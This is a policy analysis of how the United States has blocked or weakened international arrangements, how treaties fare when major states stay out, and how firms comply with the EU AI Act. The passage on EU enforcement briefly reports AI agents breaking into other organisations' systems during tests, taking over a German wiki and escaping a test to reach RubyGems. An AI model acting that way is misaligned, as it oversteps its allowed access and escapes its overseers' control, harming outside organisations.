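A country that rejects an agreement can also try to stop or weaken it. The United States has tried this with several arrangements that most other governments wanted, with very different results. So far it has blocked a worldwide charge on ships' emissions and won American companies an exemption from a global minimum tax. It has made the International Criminal Court's work harder without ending it, and it has barely affected a UN scientific panel on AI.

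The United States is fully outside only the court. It belongs to the shipping agency, the tax forum and the UN, so it could argue as a member against measures it did not intend to accept.

| Arrangement | American demand | Threat | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping emissions framework | No mandatory charge on emissions | Tariffs, port fees, visa limits, sanctions | 63–16 to approve (April 2025); 57–49 to adjourn (October 2025) | Not adopted; talks continue on a weaker text |
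| Global minimum tax | Exempt groups with an American parent | Higher American taxes on investors and companies from countries that applied it | None | Exemption from two of the three taxes from 2026 |
| International Criminal Court | Never hand over Americans | Loss of aid; later, sanctions on court officials | None after the treaty took effect | More than 100 bilateral deals; the court still works, under strain |
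| UN scientific panel on AI | No UN role in governing AI | No announced penalty | 117–2 to appoint its members (February 2026) | Panel appointed |

### How the shipping framework lost its majority

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is the UN agency that regulates shipping. In April 2025, its environment committee approved the Net-Zero Framework, a plan to charge ships that did not switch to cleaner fuel quickly enough. *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero* (Gabbatiss, 2025) describes two limits on emissions per unit of energy. The looser limit would require a cut of 4% in 2028 and 30% in 2035, while the stricter one would require 17% and 43%. A ship that missed the looser limit would pay $380 for each tonne of excess emissions, and one that missed only the stricter limit would pay $100 per tonne.

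The American delegation left that meeting halfway through and urged others to follow, but the framework still passed by 63 votes to 16. The EU, China, India and Brazil voted for it, while Saudi Arabia, Russia and other oil producers voted against. About 25 states abstained, including Pacific islands that wanted a stricter framework.

The committee still had to adopt the framework formally in October, which takes a two-thirds majority. This time the Americans stayed and opposed it. Four days before the meeting opened, three members of the American cabinet listed penalties they were considering for countries that supported the framework, including higher port fees, sanctions and a ban on entering American ports, according to S&P Global's *IMO member states delay green bunker talks by a year* (2025). Global Trade Review's *Momentum on landmark IMO net-zero deal "fading" after talks postponed*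 reported that the statement also mentioned visa restrictions and the loss of government contracts. Mongabay's *Nations delay vote on shipping decarbonization rules after fierce US resistance* (2025) adds tariffs to the list and notes that American delegates repeated the threats in the meeting.

Anita Mäkinen, a Finnish delegate, said that the Americans focused on small island states and on the big flag states, where many foreign-owned ships are registered. Delegates from one Pacific island told Dialogue Earth that senior American officials had pressed several Pacific governments to withdraw their support (*How countries failed to steer shipping to net zero*).

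On the last day, Brazil asked for a vote on adoption. Saudi Arabia instead moved to adjourn for a year, and the committee voted on that motion first. It passed by 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions and eight delegations absent. It would have failed if four of the 57 had voted the other way.

Based on the April vote, an adjournment was harder for opponents to win than a vote against adoption. If only the 79 states that voted for or against in April had taken part again, 11 supporters would have had to switch sides to deny the framework its two-thirds majority, whereas 24 would have had to switch to pass an adjournment. But a government could vote for delay without rejecting a plan it had approved six months earlier. Seas At Risk's *A year's delay for shipping's decarbonisation* points out that some of the states that voted to adjourn, or abstained, did not oppose the framework. According to Mongabay,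 only the 108 parties to the relevant part of the pollution treaty could vote on adoption, but another 27 delegations could vote on procedural matters such as the adjournment.

China, India, Panama and Kenya, which had voted for the framework in April, now voted to delay it. Japan, Greece and Cyprus went from support to abstention. Herbert Engineering's *MEPC ES2 Meeting Brief* lists eight other April supporters that either backed the delay or abstained, but does not separate the two groups: the Bahamas, Liberia, Malaysia, Malta, New Zealand, the Philippines, South Korea and Thailand. But some Pacific islands that had abstained in April now argued that a weak framework was better than none.

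### Did the threats change those votes?

Researchers at University College London (UCL) first took the switches as evidence that American threats had worked, according to India Shipping News' *Adoption of the IMO NZF delayed*. A week later, India Shipping News' *Post-mortem on IMO's Net Zero Framework discussions* gave their more cautious view that American and Saudi pressure was central but the full explanation was hard to break down.

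Governments had other reasons to hesitate. Delegates from Dominica and Papua New Guinea told Dialogue Earth that they feared higher import prices and did not know how the IMO would share out the money it raised. Several states complained that the committee had not finished the rules for certifying fuels. Some of the largest Greek shipping companies had turned against the framework before the meeting. Their opposition may explain Greece's abstention just as well as any American threat does.

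Intimidation probably explains the behavior of Panama and Liberia better than it explains China's. Shipowners can move a vessel to another flag fairly easily, so a country that earns money from its ship register has much to fear from a ban on its ships in American ports. China showed little sign of fear, since it had started charging port fees on American ships that same week in retaliation for American fees on Chinese ones.

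### The framework in 2026

In March 2026, the United States asked the IMO to stop considering the framework, according to The National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). The other members refused. At the committee's spring session, 59 states accepted the April 2025 text as the basis for further work, according to a UCL count reported in WorldPorts' *The IMO pendulum swings back towards the Net Zero Framework*. But members also agreed to consider rival proposals. The State Department claimed this as a victory and named Saudi Arabia, Liberia, Panama and Argentina as partners (Schuler 2026, *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback*).

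Support seemed to be growing by September. Observers quoted in The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* thought at least two-thirds of states favoured a central system of charges and rewards, which would have been enough to adopt one. But on the first day of its December meeting, the committee decided not to reopen the adjourned session, and no vote took place.

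*Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that the IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said forcing a decision could have made it harder to agree on the detailed rules and checks that would follow. A vote to adopt the framework could also have been overturned, because states with more than half of the world's registered tonnage can reverse an IMO vote by objecting in writing, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO fails to adopt and adjourns for one year the Net-Zero Framework*. Panama and Liberia together register roughly a third of the world's fleet, and both opposed the framework in December, according to an environmental campaigner quoted in cash.ch's *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt*. The United States has a small merchant fleet, so it needed the flag states' tonnage as much as their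 votes.

Members agreed on an outline for a new text, which Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes as weaker than the 2025 measures. Dominguez said talks in April 2027 would deal with this text, not the old framework. If members approve it then, they could adopt it in October, according to Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships*. The first compliance period for ships would begin in 2030.

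It is still unclear how weak the final version will be. The United States wants a voluntary reward scheme that would count liquefied natural gas as an alternative fuel, according to The Straits Times' *UN shipping agency talks end without carbon price deal*. WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* reports that Saudi Arabia wants to let shipowners invest in their own emission-cutting projects instead of paying a charge. Either proposal would remove most of the money that persuaded poorer countries to support the plan. The EU and Britain already have similar rules of their own, and German shipowners complain that these put them at a disadvantage.

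### An exemption from the global minimum tax

In 2021, more than 130 countries and territories agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in every country where they operate. The United States supported the idea but never passed a law matching the rules, as Fenwick's *What OECD's Pillar Two Side-by-Side Safe Harbor Means for US Multinationals* explains.

The minimum tax was designed so that a government could not protect its companies by refusing to take part. Suppose an American group earns $100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%, which leaves it $10 million short of the 15% minimum. That country can collect the $10 million with a domestic top-up tax. If that country doesn't, the United States, as the parent company's home country, can collect it under the "income inclusion rule". If the United States has no such rule, other countries where the group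 operates can collect it under the "undertaxed profits rule".

American politicians objected to foreign governments taxing American companies on profits earned elsewhere. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have raised taxes on investors and companies from countries whose taxes Washington considered unfair, by five percentage points a year up to 20 points. In June, the G7 countries reached an understanding to exclude American corporate groups from the taxes on profits earned elsewhere, and Congress dropped the retaliatory tax.

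The wider membership then had to accept what the G7 had settled. On 5 January 2026, 147 countries and territories agreed to a "side-by-side" system, according to *Pillar Two Side-by-Side Package for global minimum tax agreed* (Göbel and Behrens). Groups with an American parent can escape the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule for financial years starting in 2026 or later. The official reason, according to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026), is that American law already taxes these groups' domestic and foreign profits robustly enough. JD Supra's *What a relief* notes that the wording could also cover other countries with comparable taxes, now or in future. That wording let the members present a concession to one country as a general rule.

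The agreement still has some force. American groups must pay domestic top-up taxes, and countries that have enacted the minimum tax have committed to applying the new terms, according to EY (2026). Grant Thornton adds that the exemption does not cover 2024 or 2025 and that American groups must keep filing the required returns.

But the exemption also weakens a low-tax country's incentive to collect the tax itself. In the example, the country had good reason to collect the $10 million, because another government would otherwise have taken it. Now, if it lets an American group off, no other member will collect the money, and the country may attract investment. The United States does tax such profits, but at a rate below 15% and on an average across countries, so high taxes in one country can offset low taxes in another. A German group that was let off would still owe Germany the full $10 million.

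### Attrition at the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and other grave offences. Its founding treaty needed ratification by any 60 states and took effect in July 2002. The United States had signed the treaty but announced in May 2002 that it would not ratify it. The US government feared that the court would prosecute American soldiers, since it can try anyone for crimes committed on a member's territory.

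At first, the United States used its veto in the UN Security Council to block the renewal of a UN mission in Bosnia until the Council gave peacekeepers from non-member states a year's immunity. The Council extended the immunity once. Another extension needed the votes of other Council members, which the veto could not secure. In 2004, after photographs showed American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, the United States could not find enough votes and withdrew its proposal.

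The United States also asked governments individually to sign bilateral non-surrender agreements, in which they promised not to hand Americans to the court without American consent. An August 2002 law cut off military aid to court members that refused to sign, but exempted NATO members and several other allies. In July 2003, the United States suspended this aid to 35 countries. It eventually concluded more than 100 agreements, some with states that had never joined the court.

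In *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?* (2007), the political scientist Judith Kelley examined how the court's members responded to the American campaign. The campaign made it harder for states to stay loyal to the court after they had joined, so it tested whether they would keep their commitment under pressure. Kelley found that members were more likely to refuse the United States if they had valued the court highly from the start or had a strong rule of law at home. She concluded that some governments keep their commitments partly because they believe commitments ought to be kept.

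The campaign also hurt the United States. The general commanding American forces in Latin America told Congress that other powers, including China, were filling the gap left by the lost military training. The United States lifted the aid restrictions between 2006 and 2008. The court's membership kept growing, reaching 125 countries by the start of 2025.

Since then, the United States has put pressure on the court's staff. President Trump authorised sanctions in February 2025, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. By the end of that year, his government had imposed them on 11 judges and prosecutors. The sanctions freeze any property these officials have in the United States and forbid American companies to do business with them. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, told *Le Monde* that American companies such as Amazon and PayPal had closed his accounts. Such sanctions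 can disrupt an organisation even if every member stays loyal, because its staff depend on American banks and software.

The court has nevertheless kept working. In March 2025, the Philippines, an American ally, arrested its former president Rodrigo Duterte and sent him to The Hague. A feud between Duterte and his successor was much of the reason, but American hostility to the court did not prevent the arrest.

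### The UN panel went ahead

The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI, which makes no rules, without a vote in August 2025. In February 2026, the Assembly approved the secretary-general's 40 expert nominees by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against, according to the Associated Press. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. China, Russia and America's European and Asian allies voted in favour.

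The American delegate called the panel an overreach and said governing AI was not the UN's business. Her government announced no penalty for countries that disagreed. The panel can proceed without American support because it needs little from the United States except information. Missing that information could still be a serious gap, because the panel cannot make American companies share what they know about frontier models.

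### What made the difference?

Governments voted publicly on both the shipping framework and the panel, and the United States could have threatened them one by one in either case. It campaigned hard only over shipping, most likely because it can ignore a scientific report, while the shipping framework would have cost Americans money whether or not their government accepted it. Dialogue Earth explains that a ship must follow the pollution treaty even when it docks in a country that has not ratified it, because it would otherwise lose the certification it needs for insurance and loans. According to an analysis cited by Mongabay, a midsize carrier burning conventional fuel could have paid an extra $1.5 million a year by 2035.

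A decisive vote makes blocking possible because the objector only has to keep supporters below a threshold on the day. The United States had no such opportunity with the International Criminal Court once 60 countries had ratified its treaty. Even 100 separate agreements with individual countries could not abolish the court, and an American suspect might still be arrested in any country that refused to sign one. The global minimum tax also had no decisive vote, but a few large economies could settle its main terms among themselves, so the United States needed only one bargain, with the G7.

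The timing of a threat also seems to matter. Most of the states that abandoned the shipping framework had approved it but were not yet legally bound by it. The states in Kelley's study that resisted American pressure had already ratified the court's treaty and had something to lose by breaking their word. A threat should therefore work best after a government first expresses support but before it ratifies.

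Belonging to a bloc gives a state limited protection. Most EU members stood by the shipping framework despite the threats, but several of the same governments gave way on the minimum tax, where retaliation would have directly hit their investors.

Four cases are too few to establish any of this firmly. The United States was the objector in all of them, and three reached their turning point under the same president. All four disputes also became public. If Washington privately persuades other governments not to propose something, there is no vote to count, so blocking may be more common than these cases suggest. The shipping talks could still produce an effective charge, and the tax exemption is less than a year old. China might behave differently as the objector, since it would threaten to withhold minerals or access to its own market and could pressure a different set of states.

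With those reservations, the cases suggest that if the United States stayed outside, a cooperation body that placed no burden on it would probably go ahead, as the UN panel did, unless China led it. The draft letter telling partners to choose between the two AI groupings shows that the United States can object to an organisation because of who leads it, even if the organisation demands very little.

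The United States looks more likely to win an exemption from market-access rules than to defeat them outright. It already presses the EU over European technology rules, and members of an AI agreement could follow the tax agreement by declaring American law good enough. Members of the tax agreement kept the right to tax profits earned on their own territory. Members of an AI agreement could likewise keep rules on how companies deploy AI for their own citizens, but they would probably give up any say over how American companies train and test their models at home.

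An agreement to limit AI development could not survive the same concession, because exempting American companies would leave out the most advanced models. But the United States might not attack an agreement that restrained only its members, since American companies would gain from their rivals' restraint. Penalising outsiders, for example by refusing to sell them chipmaking machines, could bring the agreement to its tipping point, but it would also give the United States a much stronger reason to attack.

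The United States would then have few governments to persuade. It needed dozens of votes at the IMO, but an embargo on chipmaking equipment could fail if either the Netherlands or Japan refused to take part. Both countries depend on American protection.

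## Do treaties last when a major state stays out or leaves?

An agreement can also fail without anyone attacking it. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) counted 561 organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005, each with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) no longer existed. Those that died had lasted 23 years on average, and 22% of them died within ten years.

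The 39% overstates how often cooperation ended. Successors replaced 61 of the 218 organisations, as the United Nations replaced the League of Nations, and another 40 merged with or became part of other organisations. Governments dissolved 58, let 48 lapse into inactivity and allowed four to expire. These last three groups total 110, or about 20% of all the organisations in the data.

An organisation's purpose affected its chances of survival. If only deaths without a merger or successor count, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's estimates imply that security organisations were about 1.8 times as likely to die at any given time as economic ones. Technical and scientific organisations were about half as likely to die as economic ones. During the First World War and the decade after it, both existing security organisations died, compared with two of the 19 technical ones. Countries still need common postal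 rates and radio standards when they quarrel, but a defence pact can lose its purpose when the enemy changes. Organisations with many members also lasted longer, though this may be because successful organisations attract members.

Many organisations that survive achieve little. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) studied 70 organisations that promoted free trade among their members between 1948 and 2013. Gray classed an organisation as alive if it was active and its members traded with each other at least as much as expected given their size, distance and historical ties. She classed it as a zombie if it kept operating but its members traded less than that. About 52% were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead.

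Trade is a rough test, because members may trade little for reasons no organisation could change, and because some organisations succeed at something else. The West African bloc ECOWAS, for example, made little progress on trade but became an effective peacekeeper. Gray attributes much of the difference between living organisations and zombies to the quality and independence of their staff. She expects organisations to do worse where several similar ones compete for the same staff, which is a concern for the new AI bodies because few experts understand frontier models.

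### How often do states leave, and does anyone follow?

States rarely leave international organisations. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, found 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. By some calculations, states carry out only about 10% of their threats to leave. Those that do leave tend to want different policies from the other members, or to be losing power relative to them. Many use withdrawal to bargain for changes, and about half later return. The United States has twice left and rejoined UNESCO, and its third departure takes effect on 31 December 2026.

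One departure seldom leads to others, but it is more likely to if the departing state is powerful. Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, and eight other countries had left by the end of 2017. They may have left because Britain did, or because they had the same complaints.

In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) followed 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014, of which 136 died, not counting those that merged or had successors. Departures in general made no clear difference to whether an organisation survived, even when several states left at once. But their estimates imply that an organisation was about five times as likely to die in the year after a founding member announced its departure. Organisations that lost one of their largest economies were more likely to survive.

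The findings about founders and large economies probably rest on very few deaths, because only 7% of the organisations that died, or about ten, had ever lost a member through withdrawal. The estimate for large economies is so extreme that probably no organisation in the data died the year after a large economy announced its departure.

Still, an organisation might do well without a powerful member, because it may reform to win that member back or the remaining members may find it easier to agree. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the American departure from the World Health Organization may have helped the others conclude a pandemic treaty, though the organisation also lost money and expertise. By contrast, the United States stayed in the shipping talks and organised the opposition.

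These figures cover organisations that lost a member, so they are a weaker guide to agreements that a major state never joined. Four treaties help fill that gap, and the table shows how each fares on the three tests of durability.

| Treaty | Major states outside | Did members stay? | Did they comply? | Did it achieve its purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | United States | Canada left; others took no new limits | Yes in the first period, some by buying credits | Barely affected world emissions |
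| Paris Agreement (2015) | United States, for a few months from 2020 and again from 2026 | No other state had left by January 2026 | Many were late with new targets | Partly; pledges remain too weak |
| Trans-Pacific trade pact (2018) | United States | Yes, and Britain joined | Mostly | Yes, among its members |
| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | United States, Russia, China | Five left in 2025 and 2026 | Mostly, with Ukraine the main exception | Yes for many years, but now weakening |

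### Kyoto without the United States

The Kyoto Protocol limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries. To take effect, it needed ratification by 55 countries, including enough industrialised countries to account for at least 55% of all industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States signed the protocol, but President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001, partly because it set no limits for China and India.

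His decision gave Russia a veto. The United States had produced 36.1% of the group's emissions and Russia 17.4%. If the United States had joined, the protocol could have taken effect without Russia, because the other countries accounted for 82.6%. Without both, the rest accounted for only 46.5%. Australia, with 2.1%, also refused to ratify at first. That gave Japan, with 8.5%, a veto too, because the countries other than the United States, Australia and Japan accounted for only 53.3%.

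Russia used its position to win concessions. In 2001, the other countries almost doubled the credit it could claim for carbon absorbed by its managed forests. In May 2004, the European Union agreed terms for Russia to enter the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin said this would help speed up ratification. Russia ratified the Kyoto Protocol in November, and it took effect in February 2005. Joining did not require Russia to cut emissions, because its economic collapse in the 1990s had already taken them far below its limit.

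Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen calculated in 2016 that all 36 countries that took full part in the Kyoto Protocol's first period, from 2008 to 2012, met their emissions limits, though nine needed to buy credits from abroad. Much of the total reduction came from the economic collapse in Eastern Europe, which makes the record less impressive.

Canada avoided missing its Kyoto Protocol target by leaving the treaty. It had promised to cut emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but they had risen well above that level. In December 2011, the government announced its withdrawal, saying that buying enough credits to meet the target would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. It also complained that the protocol did not cover the United States or China. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, 16 days before the first period ended.

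Japan, Russia and New Zealand stayed in the protocol but accepted no new limits for its second period, from 2013 to 2020. The limits for that period covered only about 15% of world emissions. The amendment that created the period did not enter into force until 31 December 2020, the day the period ended. Global carbon dioxide emissions rose by about half between 1990 and 2012. American membership would not have prevented most of that rise, because much of it came from developing countries without limits. But the American absence gave other governments a good reason not to promise more.

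### Why the Paris Agreement kept its members

The Paris Agreement requires much less than Kyoto did. Each country chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, and the departure took effect in November 2020. The country rejoined in February 2021 under his successor, Joe Biden. Trump began a second withdrawal in January 2025, and it took effect a year later.

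Nicaragua and Syria joined the Paris Agreement in the months after Trump announced the first US withdrawal. No other country had left by the time the second US withdrawal took effect, though Argentina's government had considered it. A government that dislikes its obligations gains little from leaving, because it can set a weak target or miss a strong one.

The effect on pledges is harder to judge. Countries were supposed to submit targets for 2035 by February 2025. The UN Environment Programme found that only 60 members, which produce 63% of world emissions, had submitted or announced one by the end of September. But many countries had also been late with their previous targets, when the United States was about to return. The agency estimated that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5°C this century if all pledges were kept. It expected the American withdrawal to add about 0.1°C.

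The damage to finance is clearer. In 2025, the United States cancelled $4 billion it had promised to the Green Climate Fund, which pays for projects in developing countries. A few months earlier, rich countries had agreed to lead efforts to raise $300 billion a year for these countries by 2035. The remaining donors must now replace the American share or miss the goal. An agreement can therefore keep nearly all its members and still lose much of what attracted the poorer ones.

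### A trade pact that grew

Twelve countries signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership in 2016. To take effect, it needed ratification by at least six of them with 85% of the group's combined economic output. The United States accounted for about 60% of that output, so the pact could not take effect after Trump withdrew in January 2017.

Japan led the other eleven in writing a new agreement. They kept most of the text but suspended 22 provisions, including several rules on patents and copyright that the United States had wanted. They also dropped the requirement about economic output, so any six members could bring the pact into force. It took effect in December 2018. By 2023 all eleven had ratified it, and Britain joined in December 2024.

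The new pact was much smaller, with its eleven members producing about 13% of the world's output, compared with about 40% for the original twelve. But a tariff cut between Japan and Australia benefits both countries whether or not the United States takes part. The members can also take disputes to a panel. In 2023, a panel ruled that Canada had wrongly restricted access to its dairy quotas, and Canada settled with New Zealand two years later.

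The pact put American exporters at a disadvantage. They still faced a 38.5% Japanese tariff on beef while Australian competitors paid a falling rate. Instead of rejoining, the United States negotiated its own deal with Japan, which gave American beef the same tariff as Australian beef from January 2020. A large outsider can often get the benefits it most wants this way, which gives members less power to persuade it to join.

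### The mine ban and Russia's neighbours

The Mine Ban Treaty forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or disturbs them. It took effect in 1999 without the United States, Russia or China, and no member left in its first 26 years. Members destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines.

The treaty probably influenced some non-members too. In 2014, the United States limited its use of antipersonnel mines to the Korean peninsula and said it hoped to join eventually. But this restraint was easy to reverse. Trump relaxed the limits in 2020. Biden restored them in 2022 but sent antipersonnel mines to Ukraine in late 2024. The Trump administration removed the limits again in 2025, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*.

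Thirty-five states are now outside the Mine Ban Treaty, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel*. Only 15 of them make antipersonnel mines or keep the option to do so, and just five appear to be producing or developing them, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). Some of the others may never have wanted to make mines, so we can't attribute all of their restraint to the treaty.

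The first withdrawals came in 2025, when five states submitted notices (Human Rights Watch, *Landmines*, 2025). Each withdrawal took effect six months after its notice.

| State | Notice of withdrawal | Effective date |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

All five border Russia, and they cited the "security situation in our region", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined at around the same time, so the treaty still has 162 members, only four fewer than in December 2025. But the newcomers do not make up for the loss of states that expect to need mines. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland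 plans to buy almost 15 million mines and Finland intends to start producing one million in 2028.

Ukraine is still a member but no longer complies. In July 2025, it announced that it was suspending the treaty during its war with Russia, which has used mines extensively in Ukraine. Human Rights Watch points out that the treaty does not allow suspension and that Ukraine has since made and used new mines. Ukraine could not leave either, because a withdrawal does not take effect while the departing state is at war. That rule is meant to keep members from abandoning the treaty when they are most tempted to use mines, but it also gives a state that fears an invasion a reason to leave while it is still at peace.

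Russia had always been outside the treaty, so its absence alone does not explain the departures. Finland and Poland even joined in 2012, when an attack seemed unlikely. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 changed their view of the danger. Of the eight members with a land border with Russia, five have left and Ukraine claims to have suspended the treaty, which leaves only Norway and Russia's ally Belarus. Norway's decision to stay shows that a threatening neighbour does not make withdrawal inevitable.

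Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. Half of them were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined the Mine Ban Treaty. The treaty cannot protect people in countries whose governments and armed groups keep laying mines, but those mines do not undo its benefits elsewhere. For example, clearing a minefield in Finland would make people there safer regardless of what happens in Myanmar.

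### Which treaty would an AI agreement resemble?

The Trans-Pacific pact is the best model for arrangements whose members mainly benefit one another. Countries that share technical standards for AI can trade more easily even if the United States or China stays out. A cooperation body has a similar advantage, and it could also keep its members by requiring little of them, as the Paris Agreement does. The main risks are that it continues to exist but achieves little, or that it loses the money that made it worth joining.

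Whether an agreement to limit AI development is more like Kyoto or the Mine Ban Treaty depends on how members see the outsider. If European countries restrained themselves while the United States did not, they would mostly fear losing business and talent, as Canada feared paying for emissions cuts that the United States had avoided. They would be less likely to fear an American attack. America's absence from the Mine Ban Treaty did not drive out its NATO allies in 26 years, and the allies that eventually left did so because of Russia.

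If either the United States or China limited its AI development while the other carried on, its position would be closer to Finland's. The mine ban suggests that the agreement might still hold while relations were good and the military value of AI seemed modest, but that it would be most at risk during a crisis, when restraint would be most needed.

Mines are an old technology, so Finland could give them up in 2012 without worrying that Russia's would soon be far better. A state that stopped developing AI could fall further behind every month. It could also reverse course faster than Finland, which will start making mines about two years after leaving the treaty. If the state had kept its AI chips, it could begin a large training run on the day its withdrawal took effect. Even a six-month notice period would be about as long as the current gap between American and Chinese models.

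However, an AI agreement would need to keep far fewer states as members than the mine ban does. Almost any government can make landmines, and so can many armed groups, but only a few countries can supply the chips for frontier models. If those countries stayed in, they might be able to slow an outsider's AI development, whereas the members of the Mine Ban Treaty could never slow Russia's production of landmines.

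## Will companies comply if their home government has not joined?

Companies whose government has not joined an agreement may still want customers in the countries that have. An American developer that sells in Europe has to follow the EU AI Act, even if the US government opposes it. If it doesn't, the EU can fine it or keep its models off a market of about 450 million people.

Rules that companies follow in order to sell in one place can also spread to others. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect, after the city where the EU makes most of its rules. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, describe two forms of it. Companies may apply EU rules to products they sell elsewhere, and other governments may copy the rules into their own law. Drawing on Bradford's work, they list five conditions that make the first form more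 likely:

- The market is large enough that companies would rather comply than leave.
- Its rules are stricter than those elsewhere, since otherwise there is nothing to spread.
- The regulator has the expertise to write good rules and enforce them.
- Customers keep buying even if compliance makes the product dearer or worse.
- Making a separate version for that market costs more than selling the compliant one everywhere.

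A company can comply in Europe even if the last condition is not met, but its customers elsewhere then get a different product. Compliance in Europe alone may be enough for a government that only wants to protect people from the AI systems they use, but it is not enough for one that fears an accident with a frontier model on another continent.

### What the EU requires of frontier developers

The European Commission explains that any company placing a general-purpose model on the EU market must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Developers of the most advanced models must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce risks such as cyberattacks, help with weapons, and loss of control. Uploading a model to a public site for download in the EU counts as placing it on the market, according to Clifford Chance's *Is the AI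 act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025), so the rules cover foreign open-weight models too. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, require corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) adds that the Office can tell a company to restrict a model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The maximum fine for a model developer is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to fines for giving the Office misleading answers, according to the Spanish blog TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

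The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak 2026) had already reported the requests on the 26th.) One set of requests asked developers of advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training summary nor taken part in informal talks with the Office.

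The EU AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer in which their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relies on a Euronews report. In November, the Commission asked them for more information, including how many incidents had happened and where they had affected the EU (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). By then, campaigners were urging the Commission to use its powers to test models, impose fines and remove models from the market.

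Enforcement could be the weakest of Bradford's conditions. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that the AI Office has about 125 staff, which Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, considers far too few. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure facilities to test advanced models itself. Until they are ready, the Commission depends heavily on information from developers.

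### Who signed the code of practice?

In July 2025, the EU published a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and the list does not include Alibaba, Baidu or DeepSeek. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show their compliance in another way.

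Companies may have signed the EU's code of practice without fully supporting it. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that signatories expected lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that Google signed while warning about unintended consequences, and that xAI called parts of the AI Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation". Meta objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act itself.

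The signatories' conduct since then has been mixed. OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model before the enforcement powers took effect, while Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament about its Mythos model, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). OpenAI also filed an incident report after its agents took over a German wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. But Soares writes that OpenAI failed to file a required report about a May incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a site that distributes software.

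Meta has also resisted its own government. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in June 2026 Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed to federal review of its models. Its refusal to sign the European code may therefore have had little to do with Washington's attitude to the EU.

### Adapt, delay or leave

A company that dislikes the EU's rules can make a separate version of its model for the EU, delay the model's release there, or not release it there at all. The cost of a separate version depends mostly on whether a rule affects training or only the finished product, because a rule that affects training could force the company to pay for a second frontier training run.

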